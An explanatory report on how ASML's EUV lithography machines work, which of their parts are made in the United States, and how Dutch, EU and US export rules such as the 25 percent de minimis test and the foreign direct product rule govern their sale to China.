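# American-made EUV light sources and US influence over ASML's exports to China

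## What is an EUV machine, and who decides where it may be sold?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Only one company, ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes the machines. The machines' light source came from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and commentators often conclude from this that the US government controls where the machines go. This question matters because the makers of the leading artificial-intelligence (AI) chips rely on EUV, and the US government does not want China to have it.

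### How a scanner prints a chip

A chipmaker builds a chip from many patterned layers, one at a time, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, the chipmaker deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and puts the wafer into a scanner, the complete lithography machine. The scanner shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the coating. It prints one small area, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next. Developing then fixes the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the excess material. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, a wafer goes through hundreds of such steps and can take six months to become finished chips.

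The Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the smallest feature a scanner can print. ASML writes it as CD = k1 × λ / NA, where CD is that size, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 depends on everything else in the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

EUV's predecessor, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses 193-nanometre light and a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water helps raise the numerical aperture to 1.35, so the smallest feature an immersion scanner can print in one exposure is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner's aperture is only 0.33, about a quarter as large, but its wavelength is about fourteen times shorter, so its limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nanometres. ASML's newest EUV model, with an aperture of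 0.55, has a limit of about 6 nanometres. In practice, the features factories print are somewhat larger than these limits.

The short wavelength also makes the machine so hard to build. *Making EUV*, a company history (Hofman, 2022), explains that almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and mirrors have to replace lenses. No lamp or laser emits EUV light directly, so the source makes it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

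Chipmakers can get below 36 nanometres without EUV by splitting one layer into several interleaved exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure needs its own mask and further processing, and has to line up with the ones before it. ASML sells EUV largely on the argument that using one exposure per layer means fewer masks, fewer process steps and a higher yield, the share of chips that work. The company has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. It implies that chipmakers without EUV can still make such chips, but with higher costs and more waste. DUV scanners, the older machines, still print most layers of most chips, and a factory often uses both kinds on the same chip.

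The case for EUV is even stronger for AI chips. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more computing power into the same area and run it on less electricity. AI processors are also among the largest chips made, so a stray defect is more likely to ruin one. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's biggest contract chipmaker, uses EUV to print the leading AI processors for designers such as Nvidia. Makers of DRAM, the working memory that sits beside those processors in large quantities, have also adopted EUV. ASML attributes the 2025 growth in sales of its standard EUV scanners to processors and memory for AI infrastructure.

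The two Chinese companies that matter most here are SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and Huawei. Huawei is best known for phones and telecoms equipment, but it also designs China's most prominent AI processors and depends on SMIC to make them. Both companies have had to use immersion DUV instead of EUV.

They cannot turn to another supplier, because ASML is "currently the world's only manufacturer" of EUV scanners. Judging by the history, that position would be hard to copy. Hofman dates the start of ASML's EUV programme to 1997. The company shipped a first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, and phones containing EUV-printed chips went on sale only in 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the main customers, helped pay for the research and took stakes in ASML in return. Suppliers make most of the machine, providing about 80 percent of its bill of materials according to ASML's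 *Our business strategy*, and some of the critical EUV parts come from the United States and Germany.

### Who licenses an export from Veldhoven

Advanced chips go into weapons as well as phones, so governments treat the machines that make them as dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with possible military uses. Export controls on such goods usually start with an international list. Forty-two states, including the Netherlands, the United States and Russia but not China, take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has kept common lists of arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Each state agrees to use its own laws to control exports of everything on the lists.

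The European Union writes the Wassenaar list into EU law through Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation. The annex combines that list with the lists of three other groups, which deal with nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology, according to the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant (2021). The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the annex every year, and a company needs a licence to send anything on it out of the EU.

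Scanners come under entry 3B001.f. In the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), the entry covers any scanner that has a light source wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. An EUV scanner meets the first test by a wide margin. An immersion scanner meets neither. Its light is exactly 193 nanometres, and its nominal limit is 50 nanometres only because the entry fixes the k1 factor at 0.35.

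The Dutch government closed that gap on its own. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state add national controls on grounds of public security, and from 1 September 2023 the Netherlands required a licence for the more advanced immersion scanners. The current Dutch rule sets the factor at 0.25, which lowers the same 50 nanometres to 36. The Commission extended part of the Dutch list to the whole EU from 15 November 2025. Immersion scanners that align one layer on another slightly less accurately, to between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, remain under Dutch control alone, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). None of this changed anything for EUV, but it shows that the Dutch government can tighten its controls without waiting for agreement under Wassenaar.

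Adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take a long time because members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block it. The decision to allow or refuse an individual transfer is the "sole responsibility of each Participating State", according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. Members report certain sales and refusals to one another, normally every six months, but they do not review proposed exports in advance. One member may also approve a sale that another has refused, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, points out. The United States could therefore help to put EUV on the list, but its membership does not let it stop the Netherlands from licensing an export.

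EU states have slightly stronger obligations to each other. They record export licence refusals in a shared database, and a government that receives an application similar to one that another member has refused must consult that member first, though it can still approve the application.

The Dutch authorities decide whether a machine from Veldhoven may be exported. ASML applies to the Central Import and Export Office (CDIU), a branch of Dutch customs, and encloses a written statement from the buyer that it will use the goods only for civil purposes. The CDIU normally handles applications for EU and NATO countries and a few other close partners itself. An application for China goes on to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which can consult the intelligence services in sensitive cases. Processing takes eight weeks, according to the Dutch government's *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic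 goods*. If the application is refused, the company gets a letter explaining the reasons and can usually lodge an objection. A company can also find out whether a licence is likely before it signs a contract, by filing a preliminary application known as a *sondage*, though a favourable answer does not bind the government.

Dutch officials estimate the risk of undesirable end use from the nature of the goods, the buyer, the destination and the plausibility of the buyer's stated purpose, according to the Dutch government's *Dutch Export Policy on Strategic Goods in 2023* (2025). Answering questions in parliament, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma described the policy as neutral between countries and applied case by case, with national security as the overriding consideration (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). These criteria give the minister considerable discretion. If an ally offers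 intelligence about a Chinese buyer, or argues that advanced chips in China are a danger to everyone, the minister can take that into account and refuse the licence without changing Dutch law.

National authorities issue individual and global export licences for up to two years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an official summary of the regulation. An individual licence covers one end user, while a global licence can cover buyers in several countries. The exporter may make several shipments while the licence is valid, as the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. After the licence expires, the exporter needs a new one. A government that has second thoughts about a sale can therefore let the licence expire and not issue another. This possibility became important when SMIC tried to buy an EUV scanner in 2018–2019.

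The Dutch government rarely refuses dual-use export licences outright. In 2023 it issued 898, with a total value of almost €21 billion, and refused 14 applications. The EUV restriction does not show up in that year's refusals, because the refused goods were worth €16.7 million in total, far less than the price of a single EUV scanner, and so cannot have included a complete one. Export totals by destination give some idea of where licensed goods go. Dutch companies exported €3.9 billion of dual-use goods to South Korea, home of Samsung, and €3.4 billion to Taiwan, home of TSMC, compared with €253 million to China. These totals cover every Dutch exporter, and they understate ASML's sales to Chinese customers because immersion scanners needed no licence for most of the year.

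### The American side

The US Commerce Department runs a separate system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Under certain conditions the EAR also apply to goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American parts or technology.

The Dutch government objects to that kind of reach in principle. Sjoerdsma's answers of May 2026 concerned the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and would apply US controls to their companies if they did not. He said that each country is responsible for its own export legislation, and that the Netherlands had raised its objections with members of Congress and the US administration. ASML likewise told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, that the Dutch government determines what Dutch makers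 of chip machines may export.

In June 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the cabinet agreed that unproven allegations or foreign pressure must not steer Dutch export controls. In July the minister answered only "Ja" (yes). But the same set of answers, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), describes constant and intensive contact on export control with partner countries, including the United States. Such contact can include threats as well as information and argument. Washington might have legal power over the machine because of what is inside it, or it might have only the ordinary means of a powerful ally. It might also be able to stop the supply of parts that ASML cannot replace, whatever Dutch law allows. Which of these means does Washington use to influence the decision, given that ASML and the authority that licenses its exports are both Dutch?

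## Which parts of an EUV machine are American?

ASML's American factories make important parts of an EUV scanner, but not most of it, and probably not most of its light source. ASML's San Diego site leads research on the light source and builds the parts that supply it with tin. Its site in Wilton, Connecticut, builds the mechanism that holds and moves the mask. The laser and the main optics come from Germany, and ASML assembles the machine in Veldhoven. The origin of some light-source parts is uncertain because ASML's public descriptions are short and do not always match.

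### How the source turns tin into light

According to Fomenkov's *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (2019), a heated tank melts the tin, and gas pressure pushes it through a filter and out of a fine nozzle. Vibrations break the jet into small droplets, which merge in flight into larger ones. In that year's machines, the merged droplets were 27 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, and 50,000 of them crossed a vacuum vessel every second, travelling at 80 metres a second.

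ASML has made at least part of the droplet generator, the unit that produces the tin droplets, in California. Wolff Zatezalo (2020), in *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*, listed "several critical modules within the droplet generator" among the products of ASML's San Diego factory. One was the nozzle, a glass funnel that the factory's robotic equipment melts and polishes into shape.

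A carbon dioxide laser then hits each droplet twice. The first pulse is weak and flattens the droplet into a disc about 400 micrometres wide. The disc matches the width of the second, main pulse, so the tin absorbs more of that pulse's energy. *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016) reports that an early source without the first pulse turned 0.8 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a 2016 source with the first pulse and a better laser reached 5.5 percent.

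The German company Trumpf makes the laser, which sits one floor below the scanner. A small seed laser produces the pulses, and four amplifiers raise their power to tens of kilowatts. A visitor from EUV Litho, which runs technical workshops on EUV lithography, toured the Veldhoven factory in 2019 and found the laser much larger than the scanner.

At first, Trumpf supplied only modules, and ASML designed the complete laser with help from Trumpf's specialists. ASML later handed the design of the whole laser to Trumpf, according to *Trumpf strategic partner of ASML with help of ESI*, from TNO-ESI, a Dutch research institute that helped with the change. Jonathan Mueller, an architect of the laser at Trumpf, said ASML had found it impractical to keep a large team that mostly connected Trumpf's modules.

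The handover probably made the source less American, since ASML had done some of its work on the laser in San Diego. When ASML and Trumpf developed a module to isolate the seed laser from the amplifiers, Trumpf sent it from Germany to the San Diego lab, where ASML demonstrated it to customers. An ASML representative described this in Trumpf's interview *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, from about 2018.

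The main pulse heats the tin to several hundred thousand degrees and turns it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles that radiates strongly at 13.5 nanometres. ASML developed this part of the process itself. Its control systems have to fire each pulse just as a droplet passes, and small changes in the size and density of the flattened tin affect how much light comes out. Much of San Diego's contribution is knowledge of this kind, which isn't tied to any one component. In 2019, 21.5 kilowatts of laser light on the droplets produced only 250 watts of EUV light at the entrance to the scanner, little more than 1 percent.

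The collector, a curved mirror about 65 centimetres across, gathers the light. Its surface is part of an ellipsoid, so it reflects light from the plasma at one focal point to the other, where the light enters the scanner. An ordinary mirror would absorb EUV light, so the collector needs a coating of very thin layers that each reflect a little of it. These layers must get gradually thicker towards the edge of the mirror, because the light strikes there at more of a slant than at the centre. On one 40-kilogram collector, the German company optiX fab varied the thickness from 6.883 to 8.459 nanometres and kept it within a hundredth of a nanometre of the plan. Bühler, which supplies optiX fab's coating machines, says in *optiX fab* that the recipe took a year to work out.

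The coating was German even when Cymer was an independent American company. Fraunhofer IOF, a research institute in Jena, developed the coating technology under contract to Cymer, and optiX fab grew out of the institute in 2013. Feigl, Perske and colleagues described in *LPP collector mirrors* (2013) how their coated collectors were lasting in ASML's early EUV scanners.

It is less clear who makes the collectors now. Bühler mentions deliveries from optiX fab to the Netherlands and the United States but does not name the customers. Reuters attributes the optics that collect the light to the German company Zeiss. OptiX fab and Zeiss could both be involved, since one company can shape a mirror and another can coat it, and either way the evidence points to Germany.

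Inside the scanner, more mirrors direct the light to the mask and then to the wafer. Zeiss developed this optical system, as a Zeiss employee explained in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*. These mirrors also have coatings of more than 100 layers.

The vacuum vessel holds the droplet generator and the collector mirror, and must keep tin from the generator off the mirror. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel slows the particles that fly out of the plasma and carries tin away from the mirror. It also reacts with tin that has settled on the mirror to form a gas, which pumps remove.

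The vessel probably comes from the Netherlands, though the evidence is weak. PolicyRisk's *VDL ETG Eindhoven (Mechatronics)*, an entry in a supply-chain database, names the Dutch supplier VDL as the maker. The Org's *Jeroen Antonis*, a staff profile, mentions a VDL programme that supplies EUV source systems to ASML. Neither indicates how much of the finished light source VDL assembles.

### What San Diego builds today

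Many accounts credit San Diego with the whole EUV source, and some of ASML's own material supports them. ASML's *San Diego at a glance* says the site focuses on researching, developing and manufacturing both DUV and EUV light sources. In it, the site's head of research, Jayson Stewart, describes "end-to-end ownership of the product". But Stewart also says that the factory builds "the components", which could mean much less than a complete source.

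ASML states on its careers page that over 400 employees in San Diego manufacture "EUV Inline Refill Modules and Cymer DUV light sources". The description mentions no other EUV product.

Older droplet generators held a fixed amount of liquid tin and took a long time to refill. In 2019 ASML introduced a continuous supply, and according to EUV Litho, a technician can add solid bars of tin without depressurising the chamber. "Inline Refill Module" is almost certainly ASML's name for this system, but it is not clear whether the name also covers the nozzle and the rest of the droplet generator. If it does, San Diego still makes the whole unit. If not, ASML may have moved some of the work that San Diego did in 2020, or the careers page may just not mention that work.

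The size of the workforce fits the narrower description. The same 400 people also build the sources for DUV scanners, which ASML sells in much larger numbers. The factory seems to be growing, since an earlier version of ASML's page listed over 300 people.

ASML joins the source to the scanner in Veldhoven. The visitor from EUV Litho saw finished scanners running there with their lasers, which requires working sources. ASML's job advertisement *EUV Service center Assembler* is for someone to swap and adjust critical parts of both "Scanner and Source" in the EUV factory there.

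Public sources do not show where the vessel, collector and droplet generator are first assembled together. This could happen at VDL or at ASML's factory in Veldhoven. San Diego is also possible, but a description of what the factory there makes would be unlikely to omit this work. The claim that ASML builds complete EUV sources in San Diego therefore has little support, although Cymer developed the technology there and ASML still makes some critical parts there.

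These origins apply to both of ASML's EUV models. The newer, larger-aperture model uses a largely identical source in a different orientation, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

### American parts outside the source

The Wilton site has over 1,300 manufacturing staff, more than San Diego. They assemble and test the reticle handler and the reticle stage. The handler loads the reticle, or mask, and the stage moves it back and forth during each exposure while another stage moves the wafer. A standard EUV scanner shrinks the pattern by a factor of four, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer while staying aligned.

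The stage therefore helps determine how many wafers a scanner can process, and a brighter light source is of little use if the mask cannot move fast enough. ASML's latest standard EUV scanner, the NXE:3800E, was designed to expose at least 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) explained in *EUV Industrialization* that this required a stronger laser, more droplets per second and a reticle stage with higher acceleration.

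Wilton also makes glass and ceramic parts, including precisely polished optical elements for scanners and measuring equipment, but Zeiss makes the mirrors that form the EUV image.

ASML's offices in Silicon Valley contribute software and metrology (measuring the patterns on wafers). Much of this reaches chipmakers as separate products rather than as parts of the EUV scanner. Computational lithography software, for instance, predicts how a pattern will print, so engineers can choose the best settings before production starts. Inspection machines then measure the results on the wafer. These tools help chipmakers get more good chips from the scanner.

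ASML writes that its scanners could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without its control software. It is unclear how much of that software comes from the United States, so any estimate of the machine's American content is seriously incomplete.

Figures for the whole company give a rough idea of the American role. In 2025 the United States accounted for 19 percent of ASML's staff (8,317 of 44,209 full-time equivalents), 21 percent of its research staff and 5 percent of its patents, according to ASML's *Our approach to tax*. The patent share is a poor guide to where the inventions came from, because ASML's Dutch company pays for the research that the American subsidiaries do and owns 95 percent of the group's patents.

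ASML's American subsidiaries carry out research and manufacturing as a service for ASML Netherlands. Managers in the Netherlands make strategic decisions for EUV, including the light source, while those in the United States do so for only one business line, Cymer's DUV light sources.

None of these percentages measures the American share of an EUV scanner's value, which is the share the US rule's 25 percent threshold applies to. They include people who work on DUV and leave out ASML's suppliers, which numbered 5,100 in 2025 and provide most of the parts. Some of those suppliers are American, so a scanner may contain more American content than ASML's own US factories add. Working out how much would require ASML's purchasing records.

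### The 1,000-watt source

San Diego's importance is clearer in research than in manufacturing. In February 2026 Reuters reported from the site that ASML had developed a 1,000-watt source, compared with 600 watts in its current machines. The company first reached 1,000 watts in April 2025. More light shortens exposures, and ASML expects its scanners to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, 50% more than now.

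The researchers used stronger laser pulses and raised the droplet rate to 100,000 a second. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives the earlier rate as 60,000, while heise online gives it as 50,000. The researchers also shaped each droplet with two pulses instead of one before the main pulse, so the laser has to hit droplets 300,000 times a second.

Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, told Reuters that it reached this power while meeting the requirements a chipmaker would set. But an ASML spokesperson told heise online that the tests were a research milestone and not yet a commercial one. The rest of the scanner has to withstand the extra power and move the masks faster, so the stage made in Wilton may also need to change.

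Earlier research results have reached ASML's products. In 2019 Fomenkov, who works at the San Diego site, reported 500 watts in 15-millisecond bursts from a source that was on only 3 percent of the time. Four years later Maas and colleagues reported more than 500 watts from the source for the NXE:3800E, along with thousands of hours of reliability tests on its components. Customers now have sources that produce 600 watts.

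The 1,000-watt source also relied on German suppliers, since Trumpf provides the lasers and amplifiers. But ASML tested it in San Diego, 12 years after buying Cymer. By then ASML could have moved the work to Veldhoven, where it has far more research staff. The fact that it kept the work in San Diego suggests that the expertise belongs to a group of people who would be hard to relocate or replace. American universities help train them. Jorge Rocca, a laser specialist at Colorado State University, has taught several of ASML's scientists.

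### Parts that wear out

An EUV source needs regular replacement parts, so a chipmaker still depends on ASML and its suppliers after the machine arrives. The most detailed public figures, for the collector and the droplet generator, date from 2019, and current machines may do better.

Tin gradually dirties the collector. In Fomenkov's figures, collectors lasted for more than 100 billion pulses and lost about 0.15 percent of their reflectivity per billion. A source firing 50,000 pulses a second without pause would reach 100 billion in 23 days, but real sources pause between exposures and for maintenance. In 2016, when the machines were less reliable and chipmakers were not yet using them for mass production, 80 billion pulses took about three months. A busy factory would reach that number sooner, so it probably changes a collector every one to three months. Each change took 120 hours on an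 early model, but less than eight on the one that ASML introduced in 2019.

New collectors probably come from Germany, but used ones can be restored and put back into service. Feigl and colleagues stripped and replaced a mirror's coating with no loss of reflectivity. Fomenkov reported in 2016 that cleaning a used collector with hydrogen had restored it to within 0.8 percent of its original reflectivity. Collectors also lose reflectivity gradually, so a chipmaker that could not get a new one could carry on for a while with less light and fewer wafers per hour.

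Trumpf has its own service division for the EUV lasers, and VDL's programme for the source includes spares and repairs. Many replacement parts are used. In 2025, ASML reused 90 percent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, and it is moving more repairs closer to customers. So a spare part for a scanner in Taiwan does not always come from the factory that first made it.

Of the parts that wear out, the droplet generator has the clearest American origin. In 2019 it ran for an average of more than 700 hours, or about a month, before it needed replacing. The continuous tin supply has since removed most of the stops for refilling, but ASML's maintenance figures for the new design still listed replacing the whole unit as a separate job. A failed generator is more urgent than a dirty collector because the source makes no light without droplets. The refill modules are made in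 San Diego, and the nozzles were too, at least in 2020, so some of the replacements very likely come from there. It is not publicly known whether ASML could make them anywhere else.

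## When does American content bring a Dutch machine under US law?

A Dutch scanner bound for China falls under US law if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. The Commerce Department's audit of the EUV machine reportedly found that they did not exceed that threshold. A second rule, based on the technology behind the machine, almost certainly covers an EUV scanner, but Washington has exempted the Netherlands from its licence requirement. American spare parts remain under US law whether or not the scanner does.

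The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the EAR, and most of these rules are in Part 734, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An item that is "subject to the EAR" falls within the Bureau's jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. A company that needs an American licence must get one even if it already has a Dutch one.

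### American parts and software

The EAR apply to all US-origin items "wherever located", regardless of their value. A reticle stage made in Wilton, Connecticut, therefore remains subject to the EAR after ASML has shipped it to Veldhoven. Sending it from there to China would be a "reexport", which can require an American licence just as a shipment from Connecticut can.

This rule covers the stage but not the scanner around it. Once ASML has built the stage into a Dutch scanner, the de minimis rule determines whether the scanner is subject to the EAR. If the scanner is not, the stage can go to China inside it without an American licence.

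US licensing rules hardly affect ASML's ordinary supply of parts from America to Veldhoven. According to the control list in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, EUV scanners need an American licence only for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China but not the Netherlands.

American software that ASML sends separately from a machine, such as an update, is itself subject to the EAR. Software that comes with the machine can share the machine's de minimis exemption only if it is on the control list solely for anti-terrorism reasons or is not on the list. For any other American software, the exporter has to assess separately whether it is subject to the EAR.

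This could matter for EUV because the list has an entry, 3D002 in the index *Systems, Equipment & Components*, for software "specially designed" to run such scanners. If ASML's American offices wrote a complete program in that category, ASML might need an American licence to send it to China, even with a scanner whose American content was far below 25 percent. If Dutch engineers combined American code with their own, the result could count as foreign-made software, which has its own 25 percent test. Most accounts of the 25 percent rule leave out this possibility, which is hard to assess without knowing how much of the software is American.

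### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule compares the value of the American parts with the value of the whole machine:

American share = controlled US-origin content at fair market value ÷ value of the finished machine × 100

For China, the machine is normally subject to the EAR if the result is more than 25 percent. The threshold is 10 percent for a few countries under much wider US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea, and for some goods any amount is enough. Commerce set these thresholds by regulation, and its legal powers may extend further than Part 734 currently does.

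#### Which parts count

A part counts as controlled if it would need a licence to be shipped on its own to the machine's destination, in the form the manufacturer received it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* confirm that items needing no licence for that destination do not count. The same scanner can therefore have a high controlled American share when ASML sells it to China and a low one when ASML sells it to Taiwan.

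Controls on particular buyers and uses do not affect the calculation. Even if Commerce required a licence for every American screw sent to a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker such as SMIC, the screws in a scanner for that chipmaker would not count towards the threshold.

The American list puts EUV scanners under 3B001.f, the same entry number as on the EU list. The EUV source is not a scanner, because it cannot expose a wafer by itself. But it may still count, because the heading of 3B001 also covers "specially designed" components and accessories for the equipment in the entry.

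The definition of "specially designed" has two steps, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* call "catch" and "release". Broadly, it first catches any component meant for use in a machine on the list. It then releases some of them, including minor hardware, such as the nut plates mentioned in the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, and parts that do the same job in equipment without strict controls. A droplet generator has no obvious use outside an EUV source, and the Wilton reticle stage is also built for one kind of machine, so both are very likely "specially designed". An ordinary pump or cable probably is not.

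It is not certain that American parts of an EUV source need a licence for China, because the table of licence requirements for 3B001 goes paragraph by paragraph and does not list components separately. The natural reading is that they do, since a component would need a licence wherever its machine would. On a narrower reading, only the entry's anti-terrorism control would apply to them. That control does not normally require a licence for China, so the parts would not count. Commerce audited the machine, which suggests it thought many American components could count.

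The laser and collector do not count toward the American share if they come from Germany, however essential they are. Know-how from San Diego does not count either, because the rule excludes technology used to design or produce a foreign-made machine. This exclusion matters for ASML because its American staff contribute a great deal through research. If an engineer in San Diego works out how to double the power of the source and a German supplier builds the better laser, the American share of the scanner's value does not rise, and it may fall because the machine is worth more.

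#### Prices between ASML's own companies

In most cases, the value of an American part is what the foreign manufacturer paid for it. But ASML buys many American parts from its own subsidiaries, and it could set the prices low. If buying from a subsidiary leads to below-market prices, the rule requires the parts to be valued at what an unrelated customer in the same market would normally pay.

An EUV droplet generator may have no such price, because ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. The rule then allows another reliable method, such as using comparable market prices or the cost of production and distribution. The company has to keep a record of the method, which must fit its normal business practice.

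These methods could give quite different answers. Because ASML's Dutch company owns most of the patents, a price that covers the American subsidiaries' costs and a modest profit may leave out much of the invention's value. An outside supplier that owned the same invention would probably charge more.

Suppose ASML's internal prices put the controlled American content of a $150 million scanner at $30 million, or 20 percent. If an unrelated customer would pay 30 percent more for the same parts, they are worth $39 million, or 26 percent. The scanner would then be subject to the EAR, even though the machine itself had not changed. The exporter does this calculation itself, but Commerce can check it, as it did in its audit.

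#### A worked example

The scanner that ASML had agreed to sell in China cost $150 million, according to *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020). Twenty-five percent of that price is $37.5 million, and 10 percent is $15 million. ASML does not publish the American content of its scanners, so the content figures below are illustrative. The prices other than $150 million are also illustrative.

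| Controlled American content | Price of scanner | American share | Above 25%? | Above 10%? | Above 0%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $150 million | 8% | No | No | Yes |
| $30 million | $150 million | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $37.5 million | $150 million | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $45 million | $150 million | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $30 million | $110 million | 27.3% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
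| $45 million | $200 million | 22.5% | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether a scanner crosses the threshold depends on both its price and the value of its American content. With $45 million of American content, a scanner is over the threshold at $150 million but under it at $200 million. ASML's larger-aperture model costs far more than the standard one but has a largely identical source, so American source parts make up a smaller share of its value.

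ASML could also reduce the share by buying more parts outside the United States. In a $150 million scanner with $45 million of American content, replacing $7.5 million of that content would lower the share to exactly 25 percent. A strict threshold therefore gives a manufacturer a reason to avoid American suppliers, at least for parts that other companies can make.

Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would make a large difference if ASML's true figure is between $15 million and $37.5 million. Alper and colleagues reported that Commerce was considering a lower threshold for some cases in early 2020.

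A zero threshold already applies to EUV scanners going to China, but only if the scanner contains a US-origin chip from one of three categories of the control list (electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security). One cheap chip on a circuit board could be enough to trigger it, but $45 million of American mechanical parts would not trigger it without such a chip.

The zero threshold does not apply to exports that are exempt from certain American licence requirements. The Netherlands is one of 33 countries listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements*. The ordinary 25 percent test therefore still applies to an EUV scanner that ASML ships from Veldhoven.

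### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule sets no minimum value for American content. It applies to a foreign-made item if specified American technology or software directly produced it, or if the factory that made it relied on essential equipment produced that way. An item with no American parts can therefore be subject to the EAR.

News reports sometimes confuse the direct product rule with the de minimis rule. Van Gerven (2023) wrote in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* that the direct product rule had not affected ASML because items with less than 25 percent American content were exempt. But the two rules are separate in the EAR, and an item below 25 percent can still fall under the direct product rule. The rule had not affected ASML because either the versions then in force did not cover its sales or Commerce did not apply them.

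Part 734 now contains more than ten versions of the rule, each for certain products, destinations or buyers. A general national security version covers only the direct products of American technology that exporters can send abroad only after getting a written assurance from the recipient. Parts of the light source might meet that test because of the research done in San Diego, but it would be harder to argue that the whole scanner, with its German optics and Dutch assembly, is the direct product of that research.

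The version that matters most for EUV covers chipmaking equipment. Commerce introduced it in December 2024 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It applies when the seller knows that certain equipment, including an EUV scanner, is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The scanner must also have at least one of these connections to American technology:

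- It is the direct product of American technology or software for developing or producing such equipment.
- Its factory uses essential equipment, including test equipment, that is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- It contains an item, such as a chip, from a factory that uses such equipment.

The third connection is by far the easiest to show, because a scanner contains many chips and American companies make much of the equipment in the world's chip factories. An EUV scanner with only Dutch and German parts would still meet this test if one of its chips came from a factory with the relevant American equipment. ASML would find it very hard to build a scanner without such a chip.

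ASML does not need an American licence under this rule because the same list of 33 countries exempts the Netherlands from the rule's licence requirement. Commerce wrote the list and could remove the Netherlands by amending the regulation, without Dutch consent or any change to the machine. The audit's finding of less than 25 percent would then no longer matter.

The list also leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, so a chipmaker there that resold a used EUV scanner to China would presumably need an American licence as well as any local one.

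For the Netherlands, the exemption removes only a licence requirement. Under this version of the rule, the scanner is still subject to the EAR when it is bound for China. Other American controls on particular buyers and uses can apply to such items unless those controls have their own exemptions.

One such control concerns companies, including Huawei, that Commerce has labelled "footnote 1" on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. The direct product rule for these companies covers sales to them and items that will help make parts they have ordered. SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors, so selling SMIC an EUV scanner for that work could fall under the rule.

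The Huawei version does not have the easy test based on a chip inside the machine. Washington would have to show that the scanner itself, or essential equipment in the factory that built it, was the direct product of American technology in certain categories. But if this version applied, ASML could probably not rely on the Dutch exemption, because Bureau of Industry and Security text on the chipmaking-equipment version refers to "exclusions to the license requirements", while the text on the Huawei version refers only to licence exceptions.

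Commerce can also act quickly against a single sale by notifying a company individually that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under one of these rules and needs a licence. Officials can give this notice orally, as long as they confirm it in writing within two working days.

### Controls on how ASML uses American parts

Washington could also control the American parts before ASML builds them into a scanner. A component end-use control could, for instance, let ASML import droplet generators from San Diego on condition that it does not put them in machines for China. Such a control needs a US-origin part and a rule or licence condition that forbids the use, but it does not depend on the share of American content in the scanner.

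The EAR already include end-use controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires exporters to get a licence for certain items if they know at the time of shipment that the items are destined for a prohibited use. The equipment part of the rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that build their own chipmaking machines. Extending it to ASML's factory in Veldhoven would require a new rule.

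One problem with such a rule is that when a refill module leaves San Diego, the American subsidiary and ASML may not know which customer's scanner it will go into. Commerce could address this by requiring a licence for every shipment to Veldhoven and making ASML promise not to use any of the parts for China. ASML would then have to track where the parts went.

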